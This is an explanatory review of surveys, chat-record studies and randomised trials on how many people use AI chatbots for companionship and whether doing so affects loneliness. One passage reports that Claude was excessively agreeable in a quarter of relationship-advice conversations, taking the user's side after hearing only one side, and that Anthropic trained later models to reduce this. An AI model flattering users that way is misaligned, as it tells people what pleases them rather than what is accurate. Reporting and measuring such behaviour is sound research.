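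The survey counted people who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertaining themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, having company when lonely, discussing their feelings, role-playing, or romantic chat. Entertainment was by far the most common, at 66 percent. Only 20 percent of the group, or about 5 percent of all adults online, had used AI when feeling lonely.

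If the researchers had left entertainment out, at least 38 percent of the group would still have counted, because they had used AI for personal advice. The overall figure would then have been between 10 and 27 percent.

In Young Life's 11-country survey of adolescents and young adults, which Crossmap News reported in September 2026, more than a third of respondents said they had an AI companion.

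Bickham and colleagues ran the Digital Wellness Lab's survey between 13 November and 31 December 2025. They report surveying roughly 2,850 teenagers, though the samples they list (1,010 in the United States, 928 in Brazil and 1,076 in France) add up to 3,014. Google sponsored the work, and Bickham has done paid consulting for Google, which the researchers disclosed to respondents before they began.

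Bickham and colleagues asked teenagers how often they used chatbots to "Socialize (e.g., interact for companionship)", on a five-point scale from "never" to "almost always". They asked separately whether respondents had ever chatted with an AI companion such as Replika. Comparing the answers would show how many teenagers use general chatbots for companionship but have never tried a companion app.

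### The results side by side

The table includes the Gallup survey for comparison. "All" means everyone in the sample, whether or not they use AI.

| Survey | Age and country | What counted | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab, 2026 | 15–22, 16 countries | Ever used AI as a companion or friend | Probably all | 33% (US 26%) |
| The Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Middle and high school, US | Uses AI for friendship or companionship | All | 12% |
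| The Jed Foundation, 2025–26 | Middle and high school, US | Uses AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | All | 57% |
| RAND, 2025 | 12–21, US | Used a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | All | 19% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers, US | Used an AI companion for social interaction and relationships | All | One third |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 9–12, US | Ever used a chatbot or companion, for any purpose | All | Nearly half |
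| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | High school, US | Student or someone they know used AI for companionship | All | 42% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026 | 18 and over, US | Any of seven uses in six months, including entertainment | Adults online | 27% |
| Young Life, 2026 | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | Has an AI companion | All | Over a third |
| Bickham and colleagues, 2025 | 13–17, US, Brazil and France | Often or almost always uses chatbots to socialize | Chatbot users | US 30%, Brazil 34%, France 13% |

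The results from Gallup, Common Sense Media and Young Life are all close to one third, but they don't confirm each other because the questions were different. Common Sense Media's figure includes practising a conversation, and Young Life's counts people who say they have a companion now. The three results might well have differed if the question had been the same.

### Differences that can be checked

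Wording is the easiest explanation to check, since the Jed Foundation asked the same students about both uses of AI. It found that 12 percent used it for companionship and 57 percent used it when upset. Age, country, school and date can't explain any of that gap. At least 45 percent of all students used AI when upset but not for companionship, which is nearly four fifths of those who used it when upset.

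These students might include people like Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas quoted in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). He was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He wanted reassurance, but he might not call that friendship. A student who is overwhelmed by homework and asks a chatbot to help with it could also accurately say that she uses AI when she is overwhelmed. RAND's question applied only to students who both felt bad and asked for advice. That would exclude at least some of these students and probably helps explain why its figure was much lower, at 19 percent.

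In the survey of American adults, only 20 percent of the companion users picked loneliness from the list of purposes, but 38 percent agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone". Part of the gap may arise because the list covered only the past six months. People also tend to agree with a statement more readily than they pick the same thing from a list. A survey that includes companionship in a list of uses could therefore get a much lower figure than one that asks about it directly.

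Results also vary by country. Gallup's figure for the United States alone is 26 percent, so 7 points of the 21-point gap between its headline figure and the Jed Foundation's come from comparing Americans with young people elsewhere. The Digital Wellness Lab's results differ greatly between countries, even though it asked the same question in each.

Some of that difference may come from who took part. In the Lab's Brazilian sample, 58 percent of teenagers lived in a major capital and 56 percent attended private school, while 35 percent of the French teenagers lived in a country village. The Jed Foundation found that rural students were more likely to use AI overall, but urban students were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. If the same is true in Brazil and France, part of the gap between the two countries comes from how many teenagers in each sample lived in cities.

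Asking about regular use instead of any past use lowers the figure by a smaller amount. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 72 percent had ever used an AI companion and a little over half used one at least a few times a month, a drop of less than a third. With the same proportional drop, the 26 percent for Americans in Gallup's sample would fall to about 18 or 19 percent. That would be fairly close to the Jed Foundation's 12 percent, if the students in that survey answered about their current habits.

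The Jed Foundation's 12 percent includes students who had never used AI, but this explains little of why the figure is low. In the foundation's July preview, 4 in 5 students used some type of AI, and NPR reported 90 percent in October. Counting only AI users would raise the figure to between 13 and 15 percent.

Chance can't explain it either, although the survey is less precise than 5,500 students would suggest. Students at the same school share friends, teachers and rules about AI, so their answers tend to be alike. Researchers allow for this by dividing the sample size by

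1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of students in each school or district and *ρ* measures how similar their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than those of students elsewhere) to 1 (identical). Here *m* is about 262. If *ρ* were 0.02, the survey would be as precise as a random sample of about 880 students, and the margin of error on the 12 percent would be 2.1 points instead of 0.9. That is still far too small to explain the gap with Gallup's American figure.

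### Differences that remain guesses

Age probably explains some, but not all, of the remaining gap, and it is hard to tell how much. The Jed Foundation surveyed children as young as 9, while Gallup surveyed nobody under 15. If half of the Jed Foundation's students were in middle school and none of those used AI for companionship, the rate among its high school students would be 24 percent, almost the same as Gallup's 26 percent for the United States. But some of the middle school students probably did use AI for company, since they were more likely than high school students to use it when sad, stressed or lonely.

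Adults in their thirties and forties are about as likely to use AI companions as adults under 30. Thirty-six percent of internet users aged 18 to 29 counted as AI companion users, compared with 38 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 14 percent of those aged 65 and over. At least on this broad definition, AI companionship may have less to do with being young than the attention to teenagers suggests.

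Apart from the difference in wording, the Digital Wellness Lab's American figure may look so high beside Gallup's because some respondents agreed too readily. Combining the Lab's results for daily and less frequent users shows that more than a quarter of American teenagers who had recently used a chatbot agreed that they thought of it as a real person. Some may have meant only that it feels like one. Others may have been rushing through a paid questionnaire of 15 to 20 minutes, although the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or answered in obvious patterns.

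Young Life's result is the hardest to explain. It is slightly higher than Gallup's, though it should be lower because it counts only people who say they have a companion. The 11 countries may include more places where AI companionship is common, or Young Life may have reached a different kind of young person. Respondents may also have taken "AI companion" to mean any AI assistant, as some teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey probably did.

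The rise in AI use between spring 2025 and summer 2026, when the surveys were run, may also contribute to the spread in the figures, but it can't be the main reason because the oldest survey in the table has one of the higher figures.

The results don't clearly follow the sponsors' interests. The Jed Foundation, which campaigns for protections against harm from AI and presented its early findings to more than 200 people, including congressional staff, on Capitol Hill in July, reported the lowest figure for companionship. The survey that Google paid for found some of the highest. A sponsor's influence could show up more in the choice of which result to put first. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) has suicide in its headline, and its summary opens with the students who use AI when upset, more than half of the sample, which is much more striking than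 the 12 percent figure for companionship.

Researchers could cheaply test how much the wording of the question affects these results by splitting one sample at random and asking each group a different question, such as whether they have ever used AI for company, whether they do so every week, or whether they have an AI companion. Any difference larger than chance would come from the wording. Without such a test, a change from 12 percent in one survey to 33 percent in another is no evidence that AI companionship has grown.

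### Which surveys find users lonelier

Like Gallup, the Jed Foundation found that young people who use AI for companionship are lonelier. It also found poorer mental health and a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours among these students, and among those who used AI for emotional support, for advice on problems or when they felt bad. The Jed Foundation surveyed students through their schools, whereas Gallup recruited most of its respondents online, so the link with loneliness is unlikely to be due to one kind of sample.

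Some of the association for students who use AI when they are upset follows from the question itself. Students who are rarely sad, stressed or lonely have few occasions to use AI in those moments, so the group who do will contain more unhappy students even if AI has no effect on anyone. The companionship result is more informative because a cheerful student can also chat with a bot for company.

The suicide finding needs similar care. A history of suicidal thoughts can go back years, and for some of these students it must have begun before they used a chatbot. AI can't have caused those earlier thoughts, though it could make things better or worse for the student now. Students who confide in a chatbot are more likely than others to have had suicidal thoughts, so how it responds to someone in danger matters a great deal, whichever came first.

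Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use contributes to students' distress or follows from it. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who wasn't involved in the survey, thinks both may be happening and cites preliminary data from other researchers. The Jed Foundation's survey doesn't test that idea.

Maheux also called it remarkable that about as many young people now seem to use AI for emotional support or coping as for homework. This fits the broad measure, in which 57 percent use AI when upset and more than half use it for schoolwork, but companionship is several times less common than either.

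The other surveys are less helpful on loneliness. Bickham and colleagues asked teenagers how often they lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated, and about their nervousness around other people. They could therefore compare loneliness and social anxiety between teenagers who socialize with chatbots and those who don't, but their published findings focus on differences by country, gender and frequency of use.

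In the United States, 57 percent of teenagers who used a chatbot daily agreed that it helped them feel less lonely, compared with 27 percent of those who used one less often. The figures were 57 and 32 percent in Brazil, and 41 and 24 percent in France. The gap doesn't show that using a chatbot more would help the less frequent users, because teenagers who find it helpful have a good reason to use it every day. These results also don't contradict the finding that users are lonelier, because a chatbot can only help teenagers feel less lonely if they already feel lonely.

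Adult companion users were also mostly positive. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 77 percent of them often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, while 16 percent felt worse. Seven percent said their chatbot at times made them feel lonely, and 6 percent said it at times discouraged them from talking with other people. Fifty-nine percent would rather talk to friends and family, 11 percent would rather talk to AI, and 27 percent valued both about equally. The detailed questions went only to people who already used AI this way, so the survey can't show whether they are lonelier than other adults. It may also miss people who tried AI for company, felt worse and stopped more than six months before the survey.

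## What records of chatbot conversations show

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they understand words like "companion", but companies that run chatbots have records of the conversations themselves. In those records, companionship and friendship make up a very small share of what people type. The best-known figure, from ChatGPT, is about 2 percent. That is a share of messages or conversations, whereas Gallup's 33 percent is a share of people, so both figures can be right.

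### How researchers classify conversations

Researchers write a description of each category and have a language model sort the conversations, because a million conversations are too many for people to read and most users wouldn't want anyone to read theirs.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A program removed names and other identifying details. A language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, saw only the resulting labels. They tested the method on public conversations that people had also labelled.

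Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a tool that prompts Claude with a fixed list of questions about each conversation, groups similar answers, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups and couldn't. Anthropic has also begun running the tool for outside academics, including for *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 249,834 conversations.

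These methods protect privacy fairly well, but they make mistakes. According to the appendix, Claude will answer a question about a conversation even when the conversation contains little evidence for an answer. Mistakes matter most for rare categories. Suppose 0.4 percent of conversations are actually for company, and the model identifies four fifths of them but also mislabels 0.3 percent of the rest. It would report about 0.6 percent, and nearly half of the conversations it counted would be mislabeled.

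### The share of use that is personal

Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection and 0.4 percent were games or role-play. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9 percent would be around 50 million a day.

The 1.9 percent doesn't measure AI companionship, because it includes requests such as a man's for advice about his strained relationship with his brother, and it leaves out greetings and chitchat, which have their own category. Still, it is much lower than an earlier ranking would suggest, which put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI. That ranking drew on posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, where people are probably more likely to write about falling in love with a chatbot than about using one to shorten an email. Chatterji and colleagues think the ranking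 was unrepresentative.

In Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), McCain and colleagues started with about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. They excluded those in which people used Claude to produce content, such as stories or blog posts, and found that conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs made up 2.9 percent of the total. Most of these were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent of the total.

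The definition of companionship was fairly broad, covering anyone seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or an emotional connection with Claude or a character it played. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), Claude's labels for the type of conversation matched those of human raters 84.3 percent of the time. The raters labelled only 100 conversations, too few to show how often Claude mislabels a type as rare as companionship.

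People who sought company from Claude often talked about serious problems, including persistent loneliness and difficulty forming connections. Some long conversations began as coaching or counselling and turned into companionship. Users' language typically became slightly more positive by the end, but this may only be because they described the problem first and then discussed it more calmly.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In roughly 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Only 12 percent of those conversations, or about 0.7 percent of the whole sample, were mainly about relationships. Health and careers were each more than twice as common as relationships.

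Claude was excessively agreeable in 25 percent of the relationship conversations, compared with 9 percent of all the guidance conversations. For example, when a user complained about a partner, Claude might say the partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic used these cases to train newer models and reported that the rate for relationship advice halved from one version to the next. Users may not have welcomed the change, since it can be pleasant to have a friend who always takes your side.

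### How 2 percent of messages can fit a third of people

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each send 100 messages, 33 might each send 6 messages for company while the others send none. Companionship would then account for 198 of the 10,000 messages, or about 2 percent, even though a third of the group had used AI for it. Even among those 33 people, 94 percent of messages would be about something else.

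Many other patterns give the same total.

| People who send messages for company | Such messages out of each person's 100 | Total out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 198 |
| 33 | 6 | 198 |
| 33 | 2 from each of 30 people, 46 from each of the other 3 | 198 |
| 2 | 99 | 198 |

The share of messages sent for company is therefore a very poor guide to the share of people who send them. It would be about 2 percent whether nearly everyone occasionally used a chatbot for company or two people in a hundred used one for little else. The third row, in which 3 people send 70 percent of the messages for company, is probably the most realistic, since emotional use is very uneven.

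People also differ in how much they use chatbots. If the 33 people sent twice as many messages per person as everyone else, only about 4 percent of their messages would need to be for company. Heavier use by this group is plausible, because daily users in the Gallup survey were more likely to have tried AI companionship.

Another difference is that Gallup asked about any past use. The average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025, based on 18 billion weekly messages from 700 million users. Six percent of 26 is one or two messages. Someone who used a chatbot for company on a single evening would send far fewer over a year than someone who sent one or two every week, but would still be counted in the 33 percent.

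The same arithmetic works for conversations. If every conversation had a 0.5 percent chance of being for company, the share of people who had had at least one after *n* conversations would be

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

After 80 conversations, that is 33 percent. Some people want company from AI much more than others, so in practice it would take more conversations to reach a third. But 80 is not many, since people who donated their ChatGPT histories to the researchers Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a median of 60 conversations and an average of 162.

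The records neither contradict nor confirm the survey. An article from United Nations University used the 1.9 percent to argue that "most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, not a friend". Most users probably do, but a share of messages can't establish how most users behave. The 1.9 percent is evidence against the idea that a third of ChatGPT's users spend much of their time there looking for company.

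### Who and what the records leave out

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, and Claude is open only to adults. The Gallup survey covers ages 15 to 22, so the records leave out its 15- to 17-year-olds, except those who lied about their age. But among ChatGPT users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 percent of the messages. Even if that group had sent every message about relationships or personal reflection, these would be only about 4 percent of its messages.

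The ChatGPT sample also leaves out deleted conversations and users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People may be especially likely to delete conversations where they confessed something, so the true share of personal messages could be somewhat higher.

The sample includes only one message per conversation, and the published weights adjust for the number of messages sent each day but not for the length of each conversation. The 1.9 percent may therefore be closer to a share of conversations than of messages. If personal conversations make up 1.9 percent of all conversations and are three times as long as the others, they would contain about 5.5 percent of messages.

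Claude's users are a particularly poor guide to teenagers. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 35 percent of Claude conversations in February 2026. Programming made up 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages in the earlier study. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which partly explains why the company found so little of it.

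The largest omission from these records is companion apps. Someone who talks to a Character.AI character every night and uses ChatGPT only for homework would appear in them as a user with no interest in AI companionship. Gallup's question covered both products.

A conversation can also provide companionship even if a classifier puts it under another topic. A student panicking about an exam may get an hour of reassurance while ChatGPT explains chemistry, but the classifier would label the conversation as tutoring.

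For a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. One of the researchers read 100 conversations from each country in which users mostly shared emotions, statements or reflections. Almost none consisted only of emotional expression. For example, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. A Nigerian user had paid a large sum to an online seller who stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do.

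It is hard to say whether such conversations are companionship. The users wanted answers, and sharing a personal story makes the answer more useful. But people also confide in friends by asking for advice, and a classifier that has to assign each conversation one purpose will miss part of what the user got from it.

Between December 2022 and February 2026, these expressive conversations grew from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth or more in each country. New users don't explain the growth, because among 449 people with long enough histories, the average share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. People seem to tell ChatGPT more about themselves as they get used to it, though changes in the product could also have encouraged them.

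The participants did paid tasks online and were willing to hand over their histories, so the figure of a fifth may not be typical. Chatterji and colleagues found that 11 percent of messages were neither questions nor requests for a task, a category they also called "Expressing". Their category was looser and could include a simple "thanks", and 9 percent of work messages fell into it, so most of it clearly wasn't companionship. Its share of messages was also growing, from just under 8 percent in July 2024 to nearly 14 percent in June 2025. The Gallup survey took place a year later, so the 1.9 percent may be out of date as well.

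### The heaviest emotional users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. They followed anyone who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day and compared this group with randomly chosen users of the same feature.

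The researchers built 25 automatic classifiers to detect signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, seeking support or affectionate language. The heavy users triggered each one more often than the random group did, and some more than twice as often.

Heavy users differed much more from one another. The researchers looked at about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For most of the classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. Only the top tenth regularly showed signs of emotional use, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use is therefore not the same as emotional use, since someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours may be doing something like practising Spanish.

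A tenth of the 6,000 users is 600 people, but not necessarily the same 600 for each classifier, because the researchers ranked users separately for each one. The users studied were also among the heaviest voice users, so we can't tell from this result how common such people are among all users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of all ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is about a million people. OpenAI cautions that such rare cases are hard to measure and that its system wrongly flags some conversations.

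The share of users is five times the share of messages, so counting messages makes the group look smaller than it is. About a fifth of these users' messages would show signs of attachment if they sent an average number of messages, but only 4 percent would if they sent five times the average. Counting everyone who has ever used AI for company also obscures the group, because that total includes people who tried it only once.

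Anthropic's 2025 study provides little evidence about this group. No type of emotional conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in its sample, so the result didn't come from a few people with many conversations each. But a random sample includes only some of each person's conversations. If the study had sampled one conversation in 100, someone who sought company from Claude 100 times in those two weeks would have appeared about once.

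Records are more informative when researchers can link them to what users say about themselves. Phang and colleagues did this for about 400 of the heavy users, who had also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of loneliness, affection and seeking support in their conversations, so people's answers about friendship with a chatbot seem to reflect how they use it.

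The researchers also tracked heavy users who were active on at least 14 days to see how their use changed over time. Signs of emotional use mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers couldn't tell from the records whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives had caused the increase.

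## What experiments show about AI use and loneliness

Surveys and chat records can't show whether AI makes people lonely, because people choose how much to use it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign that amount at random. The trials so far suggest that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness within minutes, but that weeks of daily use don't reduce it and may increase it slightly.

### Why researchers assign people at random

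Suppose 600 people join a study of AI and loneliness, and 200 of them are lonely. If they could choose whether to give up AI for two weeks, the lonely ones might be more reluctant. The group that kept using AI would then be lonelier at the end even if AI had no effect. If a computer instead assigns 300 people to each group at random, each group will have about 100 lonely people. In 95 of 100 such assignments, the number of lonely people in each group will be between 89 and 111.

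Random assignment also balances traits that nobody measured, such as shyness, which statistical adjustment can't do. If the groups later differ in loneliness by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what the researchers asked each group to do.

Folk and Dunn's year-long survey lacked this advantage, so Folk cautioned in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* against calling the two-way link between chatbot use and loneliness a "spiral".

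A trial needs a comparison group because loneliness changes even without treatment. New students usually make friends during their first term, so a chatbot that had no effect could still appear to help them.

Some participants ignore their instructions. Researchers normally still count them in their assigned group, because the ones who go back to using ChatGPT may be the loneliest, and removing them would reintroduce selection bias. People who stop answering the surveys are a harder problem, since their final answers are missing.

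### Giving up AI for two weeks

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319). All normally used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any they sent from their phones.

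The one-day group served as the comparison. Its members had also signed up to give up AI, so the two groups should have started with similar attitudes to it.

Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The researchers used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire on feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. Here β is the extra change in the two-week group, in standard deviations of the loneliness scores at the start:

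β = (average change in the two-week group − average change in the one-day group) / standard deviation at the start.

For example, if the standard deviation were 10 points, and loneliness fell by 3 points in the two-week group and 2 points in the one-day group, β would be −0.10. The p-value means that if the longer break had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 3 times in 100.

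This is a small effect. At the end, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the break did nothing. If 30 percent of a population counted as lonely, reducing everyone's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations would lower that share to about 27 percent. That would be worth having across a whole country, but most individuals wouldn't notice it.

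The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, so the data fit a true effect anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.2. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still less lonely (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The estimated benefit is larger than the earlier estimate, but its margin of error is about 0.13, so the actual benefit could easily have stayed the same.

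Surprisingly, the difference lasted after people could use AI again. The two-week group may not have fully returned to their old habits, since they reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, usage didn't differ significantly between the groups. Another possibility is that the break restarted some habits that then continued. For example, a man who phoned his brother for a recipe during the two weeks might get a call back the week after.

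### What people did without AI

People in the two-week group interacted with others in person more often (β = 0.18, p = 0.02) and felt more socially supported (β = 0.10, p = 0.02). In short daily surveys, they also reported interacting with more people than the one-day group did, and the gap widened as the break went on.

The average difference between the groups in time spent socialising could have been due to chance (β = 0.13, p = 0.08), so the evidence is a little weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes a significant increase. There is clearer evidence that this gap, too, grew from day to day. Working time didn't differ significantly, so people don't seem to have worked less to spend more time with others.

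Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84 percent of these participants, and a fifth had never used it socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations, close to the small shares in other chat records. The trial therefore mostly tested the effects of losing AI help with practical tasks rather than losing AI companionship.

Participants in the two-week group described improvement in their social lives in about 42 percent of responses, little or no change in about as many, and worse or mixed results in 9 percent. In about 8 percent of responses, they mentioned turning to people instead of AI, for example by brainstorming with colleagues. Others wrote that they had more free time or felt more present in conversations.

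These accounts fit the idea that AI replaces small everyday contacts. But if AI mainly does harm by taking up time people would spend together, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping, and they didn't (p = 0.97). People who had started using ChatGPT earlier did gain more (p = 0.02), perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people for help, even if they used it for only 20 minutes a day. The finding about earlier users came from one of several follow-up analyses, so it needs repeating.

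The researchers also tested whether socialising in the first week explained lower loneliness at the end. Time spent socialising was estimated to account for a reduction of about 0.03 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social contact for about 0.05. Both estimates were at most modestly distinguishable from zero. Participants weren't assigned to socialise more, so this analysis can't rule out that feeling less lonely made them more sociable.

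### How far to trust the result

The trial's biggest weakness is dropout. In the one-day group, 74 percent completed the final survey, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group, who stood to receive a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. If the least lonely people in the one-day group were the ones who left, the survey would overstate that group's loneliness.

The one-day group lost about 37 more people than it would have at the other group's dropout rate. These people could account for the whole effect only if their loneliness had fallen by about three quarters of a standard deviation more than that of the people who stayed, which seems unlikely. The researchers also reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results.

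Participants knew how long their break was, so some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The researchers found no significant change in mood or general wellbeing, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because people who were pleased with themselves or with the money would probably have reported better moods too.

A break from AI also isn't quite the reverse of starting to use it. Someone who loses a tool she relies on has to find help elsewhere quickly, and other people are an obvious source. If she becomes less lonely during the break, we can't infer that starting to use AI had made her lonelier by the same amount.

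### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

In other studies, researchers have asked people to start talking to a chatbot. The University of British Columbia (UBC) led the study with participants closest in age to Gallup's. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with an AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers, including Folk and Dunn, measured the students' loneliness on the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

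Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a peer and by about 2 percent among those who used the chatbot, according to 404 Media. Writing one sentence a day in a journal also reduced it by about 2 percent, so the chatbot itself probably contributed very little. SecurityLab's article on the Gallup survey included the figures for texting and the chatbot but left out the one for journaling.

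Percentage changes in a loneliness score are also hard to interpret, because questionnaire scales don't usually start at zero. If answers run from 1 to 4 and the average falls from 2.00 to 1.82, the score has dropped by 9 percent. But the lowest possible score is 1, and measured from there the average fell from 1.00 to 0.82, or 18 percent. Comparing the groups is more useful than either percentage.

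Students felt less negative after talking to Sam, the chatbot, than after journaling, but this didn't lead to lower loneliness. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed more empathy to a human partner than to Sam. This led Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, to suggest that people need to give support as well as receive it.

A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, so they weren't complete strangers and could recognize each other on campus.

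The trial provides stronger evidence that peers help with loneliness than that chatbots fail to help. A trial with about 99 students in each group usually detects differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.3 if the researchers adjust for starting scores. It could easily miss a benefit or harm as small as the effect Zhao and colleagues found. UBC says in its own account that the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

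Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. Dunn said that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more valuable to more isolated people, such as older adults.

A trial of a real companion app also found little effect on loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their dealings with other people more. This trial was smaller than UBC's, so it could also have missed a small effect.

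### Personal conversations every day for a month

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which found harm. The researchers asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a comparison group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of whom had the conversations, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

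The people who talked to AI became lonelier than the comparison group. They also became less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

Before the trial, the researchers wrote in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) that AI might help people sort out their feelings and support their relationships, or might replace company and encourage them to dwell on problems. They measured loneliness with three questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, and separately with a single rating from 0 to 10.

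The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The plan was to finish with 8,000 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, and 12,365 would be enough to detect one of about 0.05. The increase in loneliness could therefore be real but too small for most participants to notice.

The harm may have come from thinking about personal problems every day rather than from talking to AI. Someone who wrote about her worries in a notebook every evening for a month might also feel worse. The French trial had no journaling group, so it can't separate the two effects. The UBC trial did have one, and the chatbot and the journal had about the same effect, though students wrote only one sentence a day in the journal and it didn't have to be about a problem.

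Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave someone slightly less inclined to call a friend or go out. The extra dinners people ate alone fit this explanation. They also make it less likely that the study's repeated reminders merely made people more aware of their loneliness.

The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), states that members of the comparison group were to continue their usual AI use and privately note any days when they discussed personal topics. The trial therefore tested the effect of being asked to have more personal conversations. Many people in the first group would never have chosen to confide in a chatbot, and they may have got less from it than people who do.

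### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). They measured loneliness with eight questions, on a scale from 1 to 4.

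The differences between these groups were tiny. After adjustment for time spent, people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything (β = 0.03, p = 0.02). Users of the two voice versions were slightly less lonely than text users (β = −0.04 and −0.03). Loneliness scores at the start averaged 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so a coefficient of 0.03 is negligible whether it refers to scale points or standard deviations.

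Adjusting for time also weakens the comparisons a little, because the assigned version affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time can therefore undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

Loneliness fell slightly overall during the four weeks, and people also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because everyone in the trial used it. The researchers note that the season or the holidays could have caused both.

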